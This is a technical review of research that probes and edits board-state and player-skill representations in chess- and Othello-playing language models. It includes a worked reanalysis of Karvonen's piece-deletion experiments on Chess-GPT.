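# Editing board-state and player-skill representations inside chess-playing language models

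## Chess models that read only move strings, and how their activations are read and changed

A chess-playing language model is a neural network trained to continue written records of chess games. Some of these networks, called move-string models, are trained only on moves in the order people played them, without the rules or a picture of the board. As such a model reads a game, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. Researchers can use these to work out which piece is on which square and roughly how strong the players are, although neither is written in the game's text.

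A researcher can also change the model's activations so that they correspond to a board with one pawn fewer, or to a game between better players, and then check whether the model's moves change to match. These experiments bear on a dispute about language models in general. Some people think these models build a world model, roughly an internal state that represents the real situation and helps produce the output. Others think they rely on surface statistics, which are regularities among the symbols that predict the next symbol without tracking the situation. Chess is convenient for studying this question because anyone who knows the rules can replay the text and work out exactly where every piece stands.

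### Moves as text

Chess notation names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. PGN (Portable Game Notation) records a move as the piece and its destination square, with no letter for a pawn. UCI (Universal Chess Interface) records the start and end squares. If White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares, the move is written "e4" in PGN and "e2e4" in UCI. A language model reads either notation as a sequence of units called tokens, and the model's designer chooses how to split the text into them.

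| Notation | The three moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PGN, cut into characters | 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 | 13 tokens: 1, full stop, e, 4, space, e, 5, space, 2, full stop, N, f, 3 |
| UCI, cut into squares | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 | 6 tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3 |

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) took the first route. Its two models, known as Chess-GPT, have a vocabulary of 32 characters. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) took the second, with a vocabulary of 77 tokens, 64 of which represent squares.

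The two notations omit different information. "Nf3" shows that a knight moved to f3 but not which knight or from where, while "g1f3" gives both squares but not the piece. With either notation, a reader must have followed the game from the start to know what just happened.

Training is the same in both cases. After every token, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a game begins e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, training raises the probability of f3 after the first five tokens. That example doesn't indicate that e2 and h3 would also have been legal, or that g4 would have been illegal.

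Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, list what it takes to specify a chess position: the contents of 64 squares, whose turn it is, which castling rights remain, whether a pawn can capture en passant, and two move counters. Training gives a move-string model none of this information, not even the starting position, and no reward for winning. Davis and Sukthankar (2024), in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, a study of the model that Toshniwal and colleagues built, stress that it only predicts the most likely next move and does not play to win.

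### A start square as a prompt

Toshniwal and colleagues were the first to use chess systematically to test whether a language model tracks the state underlying its text. UCI notation made this very easy to test because every move begins with a start square. They fed the model a game up to some point, added the start square of the next move, and took the model's top prediction as the destination of the piece on that square.

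The running example is the game e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, followed by the token f1. White has a bishop on f1 that can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model answers g1, it has probably failed to track which type of piece is on f1, since bishops never move sideways. If it answers g2, it has probably failed to track the white pawn on that square. The test uses only the model's ordinary output.

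They trained a 12-layer model from scratch on 200,000 games and tested it on 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 single moves into games outside the training set, excluding pawn moves. Its top prediction was a legal destination 97.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% when trained on 50,000 games and 74.0% when trained on 15,000. The model trained on 200,000 games predicted the exact move the human played in 52.0% of cases, compared with about 20% for a random pick among the legal squares.

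With 15,000 training games, 168 of the 1,000 answers were moves that the piece on the start square could not make on any board. With 200,000 games, only one was. Mistakes that involve other pieces fell more slowly. Moves through a blocked path went from 48 to 10, and moves that leave the player's own king in check went from 40 to 12. The model seems to track which piece stands on f1 more easily than what stands between f1 and a6.

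The legal move rate dropped from 97.7% to 91.9% when the prompt gave the start square of a movable piece other than the one the human chose. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest a few reasons, including that the model may mimic the avoidance of blocked paths and checks in its training data without having learned a general procedure. More data has since raised legal move rates to 99.6% and 99.8% for the two Chess-GPT models. But a model trained on millions of human games might produce legal moves in human games for more than one reason.

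Walker and Lyons give some grounds for that worry. Training gave their networks the correct board after every move, so they are not move-string models. The largest networks reproduced the complete board state without error at 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in human games, compared with 96.60% to 99.03% in random legal games of the same length. If even networks trained with the correct board do worse on positions unlike those in human games, then making legal moves in human games is weaker evidence of board tracking than it first appears.

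### The residual stream

The prompt test examines only the model's output. Karvonen notes that Toshniwal and colleagues did not investigate their model's internal representations, but later work turned to such representations.

A transformer, the type of network in all of these models, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Chess-GPT the list has 512 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (8 or 16 of them), and each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

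x(next layer) = x + what the layer computed

This running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own, and a layer can add information from earlier positions, so the vector at move 30 can depend on a capture at move 12. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

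Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so applying the final matrix after an earlier layer shows what the model would have output at that point. Davis and Sukthankar did this with the model of Toshniwal and colleagues on the opening moves of 1,000 games. By layer 9 of 12, the early output pointed in nearly the same direction as the final one, with a median cosine similarity of 92%, where 100% would mean an identical direction. Edits meant to influence the choice of move should therefore probably be made before the last few layers.

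### Reading the stream with a linear probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that tries to read some property off the stream. For one square of the board it has the form

P = softmax(xW)

where x is the 512-number vector and W is a table of 512 rows and 13 columns. The columns stand for the 13 things a square can hold: nothing, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Each column is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the score for "pawn" is high when x points along the pawn column. The researcher knows the true board from replaying the game, and uses it to train W while leaving the chess model itself untouched.

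Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for every square and every layer on 10,000 games, and tested the probes on 10,000 others. For White's moves, he read the residual stream at the full stop before the move, such as the one at the end of "1.e4 e5 2.", where the model is about to choose. His best probe classified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. A linear probe cannot work out the board by itself, because the board is not a linear function of the moves, so the gain of about 25 points must come from something the model computed.

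A model does not necessarily use what it computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a hidden label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model's scores for the answers "0" and "1" are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is either −2 or −1, so it reveals Z exactly. But the first score is always larger, so the model always answers "0".

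Real language models can similarly hold information that their output does not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on a model's last layer, using only trials where the model had answered incorrectly. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post that preceded the paper, Karvonen wrote that his evidence would be stronger if he had also intervened on the model, but that he had run out of time.

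### Changing the stream with an edit

The intervention he had in mind is simple to write down:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at some layer, v is the edit vector (a direction the researcher chooses), and α is the scale, which sets how far x moves along v. The later layers run as usual on x' instead of x, and the text of the game doesn't change.

Three dimensions are enough to see how this works and how it can fail. Let x = (3, 1, 3), and suppose that a probe for the square c2 takes the first number as its score for "pawn" and the second as its score for "empty". The scores are 3 and 1, so the probe gives the pawn a probability of 88%. To delete the pawn, choose v = (−1, 0, 0) and α = 3:

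x' = (3, 1, 3) + 3 × (−1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 3)

The scores are now 0 and 1, and the probability of a pawn falls to 27%, so the probe classifies c2 as probably empty.

Whether the model now treats c2 as empty depends on which number its later layers use when deciding whether to move the c2 pawn, and the probe cannot detect this. If they use the first number, which has dropped from 3 to 0, the model should look for another move. If they use the third number, which matched the first in every game the probe was given, that number is still 3 and the model goes on moving a pawn that the probe now reads as gone. Decoding could not have distinguished these two models before the edit. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) describes this as the difference between reading a model's state and writing to it, and warns that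 a probe can be good for reading and useless for writing.

An edit can also change features it was not aimed at. If the direction for a pawn on the neighbouring square d2 is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the edit lowers that pawn's score from 4.2 to 2.4. Directions in a real model overlap like this, and a larger α makes the unintended changes worse. Karvonen reports that when he made the edit too large, Chess-GPT produced illegal moves and random characters. A change in the moves is therefore only weak evidence that an edit worked as intended. The moves have to change in the particular way that the new board requires, and more than they do under some comparison, such as making no edit or adding a random vector of the same length.

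There are two common ways to choose v. One is to take it from the probe, by adding or subtracting a column of W. The other, called contrastive activations, works without the probe. It averages the stream over each of two contrasting sets of games and uses the difference between the averages as v. This second method is better suited to properties of a whole game than to properties of a single square.

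### The board and the players

These tools can test whether a move-string model chooses its moves using the board that a probe decodes from its activations. The test is fairly strict because an edit that removes a piece makes some legal moves illegal and a few illegal moves legal, and a chess program can list both. If the model uses the edited board, its moves should be legal on that board, even though its input text still describes the original one.

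The model may also act on an estimate of how strong the players are. Human players vary widely in strength, and expecting more blunders from beginners makes next-move predictions more accurate. An Elo rating measures playing strength, and the gap between two ratings gives an expected score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available game points. The ratings never appear in the training text, so strength is a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the text without being written in it. Davis and Sukthankar state that the model of Toshniwal and colleagues plays stronger moves when the game so far looks strong and weaker moves when it looks weak, but they present this as a consequence of how the model was trained and report no measurement.

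Player skill is harder to measure than the position of a pawn. No rule determines which moves a 1,500-rated player may make, so the test of an edit has to be whether the model wins more or fewer games. Karvonen also concedes that a skill probe might be detecting some other feature of the game that mostly goes along with skill.

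## Changing the board inside an Othello model

Editing a decoded board began with work on Othello, a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board, but one move can recolour discs several squares away, so the legal moves depend on colours that are not in the written record of the game.

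Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can fill. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

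### Editing by gradient descent

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, these misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on a network with random weights. A non-linear probe with one extra layer cut the error to 1.7%, but its error on the random network stayed above 25%.

A non-linear probe has no fixed direction for "white disc on E6", so there is no vector to add. Li and colleagues instead adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the board they wanted:

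x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the desired board, and ∂L/∂x is how much that error changes with a small change in each number in x. Each step moves x slightly towards the desired board, and α sets the step size. They did this only at the last token, starting at layer 4 and repeating it at every later layer.

The researchers scored each edit by counting the legal moves on the edited board, taking that many of the model's most probable moves, and comparing them with the legal ones. If the new board allows 8 moves and the model's top 8 contains 7 of them, the score is 2 errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move it displaced. Across 1,000 positions, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The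 second result is more impressive because the training games can't have contained those boards.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so the researchers relabelled the discs of the player about to move as "mine" and the opponent's as "yours". Linear probes with these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels.

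Some algebra shows how the labels can matter this much. Let m be 1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe would need weights a and b and a threshold c such that am + bt is above c for black discs and below c for white ones. For the two black cases, both a + b and −a − b must exceed c, and adding them gives 0 > 2c. The two white cases likewise give 0 < 2c, so no such weights exist. The 75% is also about what one would expect from a probe that can't distinguish black discs from white ones. Roughly 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the discs at random would score about 76%.

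Linear directions made gradient descent unnecessary for editing the board. Nanda and colleagues instead added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for a square to the residual stream at each layer. This changed a disc's colour about as well as the older method did, and erased discs with fewer errors (0.02 compared with 0.11).

| Edit | Source | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
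| Recolour a disc, gradient descent | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Recolour a disc, vector addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc, vector addition | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Subtract the "just flipped" direction | Nanda and colleagues | 1.686 | 0.486 |

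The researchers could also decode whether the latest move had flipped a disc. Subtracting the direction for "flipped" (last row) pushed the model towards moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour, but it left more errors than editing the square directly.

### Layers that undo an edit

An edit at one layer doesn't necessarily last. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change held only after they repeated the edit at later layers. Those layers can still use information about the real game from earlier token positions, which the edit doesn't change. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed.

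Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They took two possible moves from the same position, ran the model on the second, and changed its activations to match the board after the first. If the edit worked, the model's scores for the next move should resemble those it gives after the first move. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no apparent effect, even though the probes were close to their most accurate there. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that too few layers remain to work out new legal moves from a new board.

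A one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read its board about as well as the first layer of the 8-layer model (roughly 91%). But Hazineh and colleagues found that editing this board representation didn't steer the one-layer model's moves, while a four-layer model responded to edits much like the 8-layer model. The one-layer model seems to hold a readable board but choose its moves some other way, although the edit could also have failed because the probe found the wrong direction.

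Even the full model may not depend on the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the first one where the probe reads the whole board correctly. They suggest that the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves, and other researchers have since described Othello-GPT as a collection of many local rules. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model relies on surface statistics late in the game, when few moves remain. Yet Nanda and colleagues' edits after move 30 still cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they edited many layers, which leaves the model less chance to restore the original board.

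### Editing more than one square

Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model on 5 million random games and got near-perfect edits from a single addition at layer 4. Some edits also changed squares they weren't meant to. In one position, recolouring the disc on the corner square A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the edit also recoloured the disc on B2. The model then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but illegal on the board the probe read after the edit.

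Baldwin could not tell whether the model itself overlaps neighbouring squares or the probe had merely learned that neighbouring discs tend to match. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, offer evidence on this. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three contents on each of 64 squares. Their probe builds each direction from shared parts:

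score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

The 52-dimensional vector rₛ represents the square, the 2-dimensional vector f꜀ represents its contents, and B is a 52 by 2 matrix computed linearly from the residual stream. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size with a standard method gave only 85% accuracy.

The square vectors reflected much of the board's layout. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, this fell to 24%. Some of this match with the board therefore comes from the games, but the model seems to add more.

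Lee and colleagues edited a square by swapping its contents vector in B and converting the change back into a change in x. Errors fell almost to zero, even when they edited several squares at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well, so the extra structure helps to explain the directions more than it improves the edits. They tried a range of scales on each test position, which makes good results easier to get than fixing one scale in advance. They don't claim that Othello-GPT stores the board in this factored form.

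Baldwin replaced the whole board. He chose the probe scores he wanted for all 64 squares, ran the probe backwards with a pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none), and overwrote all 512 numbers at one layer with the result. This erased everything in the stream that the board probe doesn't read, but the model still mostly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. In roughly 28,000 tests, the model gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement was made at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. After an earlier replacement, the board mostly reverted to that of the real game. A later one removed other information the model needed to find legal moves.

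### Whose turn it is, and what kind of player

Baldwin also edited properties that don't belong to any one square, including whose turn it is. Counting moves is usually enough to work out the turn, but a player with no legal move must pass, which breaks the alternation. His probes identified the player to move with over 99% accuracy, and the directions for "Black to play" and "White to play" were nearly opposite.

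Adding the "Black to play" direction after layer 1 changed the decoded board over the next few layers. The model rebuilt it with the colours largely exchanged, as the mine/yours coding would require. The rebuilt board had mistakes, and in one example the model gave two illegal moves the same probability as the legal ones. The edits failed in the first few moves of a game but worked consistently later. They worked best at layer 1, and edits at later layers needed a larger scaling factor.

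The other property was artificial. Baldwin generated 5 million games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. Players chose the legal move that ranked closest to their corner 80% of the time, and a random legal move otherwise. He trained a new model on these games. The favoured corner is not stated in the text, so it is a latent variable, like player strength in chess. A probe identified it with 99% accuracy.

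Editing it was much harder. With careful tuning, Baldwin could make the model's top move the one closest to the top right corner instead of the top left, but the move closest to the top left still ranked second. He never managed to switch the preference to the opposite corner. The effect of editing a single layer did not last, and scaling up the edit made the model give all moves, legal or not, similar probabilities.

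The 99% accuracy was less informative than it looked, because the same kind of probe reached 93% on the model trained on unbiased games, whose training did not require it to represent a favoured corner. A player who favours the top left ends up with discs there, so a probe can achieve most of its accuracy from the board position. Baldwin calls this entanglement, meaning that the direction for one property also contains part of another.

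Suppose the first number in x represents discs in the top left and the second represents the player's preference. Both are high in the same games, so the probe uses both, and the direction for removing the preference is (−0.8, −0.6). To lower the second number by 3, we must scale this direction by 5, which also lowers the first number by 4 and damages the board representation. Baldwin saw something similar in the real model. The edit immediately disrupted the decoded board, and later layers gradually restored it, which they could do because the moves in the text still described the original board.

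### Two sets of rules in one model

A variable that never appears in the text can be easier to edit than this. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on equal mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move recolours only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs, and it only has to touch one of the player's own discs to be legal.

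Chawla and colleagues edited the model's internal board in one game using probe directions learned from another. These directions worked nearly as well as the game's own, even between standard Othello and DelFlank, whose directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67. The model apparently uses much the same internal board for both games.

A third variant kept the standard rules but scrambled the names of the squares. Its probe directions had a similarity of 0.03 to the standard ones, about what chance would give. A single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. When Chawla and colleagues fed the model ordinary games and rotated its residual stream at any one of the first seven layers, its predictions in the scrambled vocabulary were near-perfect.

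Many openings are legal under both standard Othello and NoMidFlip, so a model can't tell from the moves alone which rules apply. After such openings, Chawla and colleagues measured how the model divided probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The standard Othello moves got 48%. Editing a small group of components in layers 4 and 5 raised that share to 68% or cut it to 1%, depending on the direction of the edit. As a control, they edited a different component in layer 5, and the share stayed at 48%. In a related test, adding a vector at layer 5 that represents the choice of game shifted the model's moves but barely changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board.

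So a model can represent a variable that its input never states, and an edit can change that variable without damaging the model's representation of the board. The same moves can occur under either set of rules, whereas in Baldwin's case a player's favourite corner shows directly in where the discs are. The layer at which edits work also varies. For DelFlank, edits of the game's identity worked at layers 2 and 3 and did almost nothing at layer 5. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so the effective layers may differ in another training run.

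### The model trained on human games

All of these error counts and edits come from models trained on computer-generated games. Li and colleagues also trained Othello-GPT on games between people, 7,605 from one website and 132,921 from another. This model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best non-linear probe misread 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games. Karvonen reports that techniques that had worked on the model trained on computer-generated games gave poor results on the one trained on human games.

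He suspected that the dataset was too small. Predicting good moves may also require something different from predicting legal ones. Random play makes every legal move equally likely, so a model trained on it has to find them all. A model of human play can give a terrible legal move almost no probability. The error count is therefore a poor test of that model, because a low count requires every legal move to rank near the top. When Li and colleagues used edits to map which squares influenced a prediction, the model trained on random games depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal, while the model trained on human games also responded to many others.

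For Chess-GPT, Karvonen downloaded 16 million human games, 120 times as many as in the larger Othello collection. A successful edit in chess could show that training on human games is enough to produce an editable board representation, but it couldn't establish why the Othello model had done worse, because both the game and the amount of data had changed.

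## Removing a piece from Chess-GPT's internal board

Karvonen deleted single pieces from the board he could decode from Chess-GPT, and about nine in ten of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board. Chess-GPT learned from human games, and at least 99.6% of its moves are legal without such edits. A failed edit would be harder to interpret in the Othello model trained on human games, because its top prediction was illegal about once in every 20 moves and the failure might only have shown that it tracked the board badly.

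### Two models and their training

Karvonen trained both models on the same 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the larger one has 16 layers and 50 million. Each can read 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns (one move by each player).

The training text contained 6.5 billion characters. Karvonen's settings (600,000 steps, each with 100 sequences of 1,023 characters) imply that each model went through it about nine times, which might be enough to memorise some games. To check, he compared a random sample of 100 games the model had played with the training games, and by the tenth turn none matched. Against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, the smaller model scored 46% and the larger one 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Karvonen puts that level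 at roughly 1,300 Elo.

### Sixty-four probes per layer

Each layer has its own 64 probes, one per square, each with 512 × 13 = 6,656 weights. Karvonen labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello discs, so he needed one set of 64 probes for when White is about to move and another for when Black is.

The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the 16-layer model and 99.1% on the 8-layer model. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, while the 16-layer model needed 12 layers to reach a similar level. Karvonen finds this surprising, because one might expect a model to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

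Probes scored about 75% on untrained networks partly because many squares are easy to guess. Every game starts from the same position, and a few turns later most rooks and kings are still on their starting squares. An untrained network's activations still contain information about how far into the text it is, so a probe can learn that a1 usually holds a rook at turn 5. Empty squares are also common. On the untrained networks, the probes' F1 score (which combines how often a predicted label is right with the share of real cases found, and is at most 1) was about 0.82 for empty squares but only 0.47 to 0.68 for the various pieces. On the trained models, it was at least 0.97 for empty squares and every type of piece.

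The chess experiments in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) exclude pieces on their starting squares, because these correlate with position in the text. Ignoring those pieces and all empty squares lowered a linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the high accuracy on the trained model can't come mainly from pieces that never moved.

### From squares to whole boards

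Per-square accuracy makes the decoded board look better than it is, because one wrong square is enough to make the whole board wrong. If errors on different squares were independent, the best probes would read a whole board correctly with probability

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

and nearly one board in four would contain a mistake. For the 8-layer model the same calculation gives 0.991⁶⁴ ≈ 0.56.

The errors probably aren't independent. If a probe puts a knight on d2 when it is really on f3, two squares are wrong at once. At the same error rate, errors that cluster like this leave more boards entirely correct than independent errors would. An error rate of 0.4% means an average of 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 wrong squares per board, so however the errors are distributed, at most 25.6% of boards can contain an error and at least 74.4% must be entirely correct. For the smaller model, this minimum is 42.4%.

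Karvonen reports only the per-square figures. Walker and Lyons built their benchmark around exact boards, and they point to an earlier test, Cooper's PGN-to-FEN (2025), in which off-the-shelf language models must give the exact final position of a game. Chess-GPT's decoded board is good but far from flawless by that stricter standard.

The 16-layer model still makes legal moves 99.8% of the time. The two numbers are compatible because a misread pawn on a7 rarely affects whether White can play Nf3. The model may also hold information about the board that a linear probe misses.

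### The edit, step by step

Karvonen's deletion test works as follows, using his example of a white pawn on c2.

1. Give the model the text of a game up to the full stop before one of White's moves, and take the most likely character at each step until the move is complete. Here the move is c3.
2. Replay the game to find which piece that move uses. Here it is the pawn on c2.
3. Make a second copy of the real board and take the pawn off c2.
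4. Take the "my pawn" column of the probe for c2, and subtract a multiple of it from the residual stream at the chosen layers.
5. Leave the text unchanged, sample five new moves from the edited model, and check each one on the board without the pawn.

If w is the probe's column and α is the scale, the fourth step is

x' = x − α w/‖w‖

Dividing by the length of w makes α the distance that x moves at each layer. In the fifth step, Karvonen sampled characters in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the five moves could differ.

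Karvonen explains the choice of piece in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments. Removing a random piece would leave most of the likely moves legal, so even a model that ignored the edit would do well. Removing the piece the model was about to move makes the test much harder to pass by accident. His published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, skips positions where that piece is the king, since a legal chess position needs both kings.

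### Results on 5,000 positions

Karvonen sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions, both with and without the edit. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on each board.

| Model | Edit | Original board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers | piece removed | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers | none | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers | piece removed | 81.8 | 90.4 |

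Without the edit, about 59% of moves were illegal on the board with the piece removed, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. The edit cut this to 8.0% in the larger model and 9.6% in the smaller one.

These are percentages of moves, not of positions. Karvonen describes an edit as successful when all five moves are legal, but he doesn't report how often that happened. An average of 0.4 illegal moves per position means at least 60% of positions had none. If each move's legality were independent of the others, about 66% of positions (0.92⁵) would have none.

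The percentages also can't be compared with the error counts for Othello, which required every legal move to rank near the top. Karvonen checked only whether the moves the model produced were legal, a test better suited to a model of human play.

### Does the edit only suppress one piece?

The 92.0% score does not by itself show that the model treats c2 as empty, because the edit might only make the model less likely to move the c2 pawn. The model would then pick its next most likely move with another piece. Nearly all such moves are legal whether or not there is a pawn on c2, so the model could still score close to 100% on the edited board.

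The column for the original board helps answer this. Removing a piece makes new moves possible. With the c2 pawn gone, a queen on d3 can move to c2, and a rook on c1 can move up the file through c2. If the edit only suppressed the pawn's moves, the model should almost never make these new moves, since they are illegal on the board its text describes.

Karvonen's script checks every sampled move on both boards, so we can subtract one percentage from the other. Let E be the set of sampled moves that are legal on the edited board and O the set that are legal on the original. The share that is legal only on the edited board is

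P(E and not O) = P(E) − P(E and O) ≥ P(E) − P(O) = 92.0% − 85.4% = 6.6%

The subtraction gives a minimum for the share of moves legal only on the edited board, because any moves legal only on the original board would cancel out some of them. The share can't exceed 14.6%, the proportion of moves that were illegal on the original board, so it lies between 6.6% and 14.6%. For the 8-layer model, it lies between 8.6% and 18.2%.

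Without the edit, 99.9% of the larger model's moves were legal on the original board, so at most 0.1% could have been legal only on the edited one. Suppression alone would raise this share a little, because the probability taken from the pawn's moves would go to other moves. If those moves gained probability in proportion to what they already had, and every position were average, their share would grow by a factor of 1/0.405, or about 2.5. This would raise 0.1% to 0.25%, far below 6.6%.

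Suppression alone therefore can't explain the results. In at least some positions, the edit made the model treat the square as available to other pieces.

General damage to the model's tracking of pieces is unlikely to explain how often its illegal moves were legal on the edited board. Such damage would produce more moves into occupied squares, and a few would land on c2 by chance. But most of these mistakes should be illegal on both boards, because removing one piece makes only a few more moves legal. Of the 14.6% of moves that were illegal on the original board, at least 6.6 points, or 45%, were legal on the edited board. For the smaller model, the share was at least 47%.

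A few of these moves may be newly valid only because of notation. If White has knights on b1 and f3 that can both reach d2, PGN requires "Nbd2" or "Nfd2", and the chess library in Karvonen's script rejects a plain "Nd2" as ambiguous. Removing the f3 knight makes "Nd2" valid. A model that then wrote "Nd2" would be responding to the missing knight, but not by using the square it left empty.

Karvonen compared the edit only with no edit. Without a control such as a random vector of the same length or the vector for a different piece, the case against general damage rests on the pattern of the moves. The 6.6% also doesn't show how fully the model incorporates the change, because players would rarely want to move onto the empty square even if the piece were really gone, and Karvonen didn't measure how often the model would do so on a real board without the piece. The result doesn't require a complete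 internal board either. A model that stored which squares are free, and used this in many separate rules about where pieces can go, might respond in the same way.

### Which layers respond

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time. The figures below are the percentage of the model's moves that are legal on the board without the piece. The unedited model scores 41.0%.

| Edited layer | Legal moves (%) | Change from the unedited model (points) |
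|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0 | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 | +1.5 |

Layer numbers here count from 1, as in the headings of Karvonen's table. His caption and code count from 0, so the best layer, "layer 4" in the caption, is layer 5 here.

A single edit at layer 5 came within five points of the best result from editing several layers. Layer 5 is one layer before the probes were most accurate, at layer 6, and Baldwin found the same order in Othello. A representation seems easiest to change while later layers can still use it, rather than when it is most complete.

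The result at layer 8 is evidence against the objection that subtracting the pawn vector works by suppression, lowering the scores of the characters that spell the pawn's move. Layer 8 is the last layer, so an edit there can change the scores for the next character only through the final matrix. If the objection were right, the edit should have worked there too, but the legal move rate stayed within two points of the unedited model's. The edit apparently works only when later layers process it.

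Editing at layers 1 and 2 gave much worse results than not editing at all. The probe still decodes the board poorly at these layers, so its direction probably has little to do with the piece, and subtracting it may disrupt information the early layers use to read the text. Karvonen notes that single-layer edits need a larger scale and are very sensitive to the choice of layer.

He got his best results by editing several layers at once. In the 8-layer model, he edited layers 5 to 8 with a scale of 1.5. In the 16-layer model, he edited every second layer from 6 to 14 with a scale of 2.0. In general, the more layers he edited, the smaller the scale had to be, because each layer adds to the total change.

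### Which characters the edit reaches

In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues edited only the last token, so later layers could restore a disc. Karvonen's script subtracts the vector at every character position and continues to do so while the model writes its move, which leaves later layers fewer places from which to recover the missing piece.

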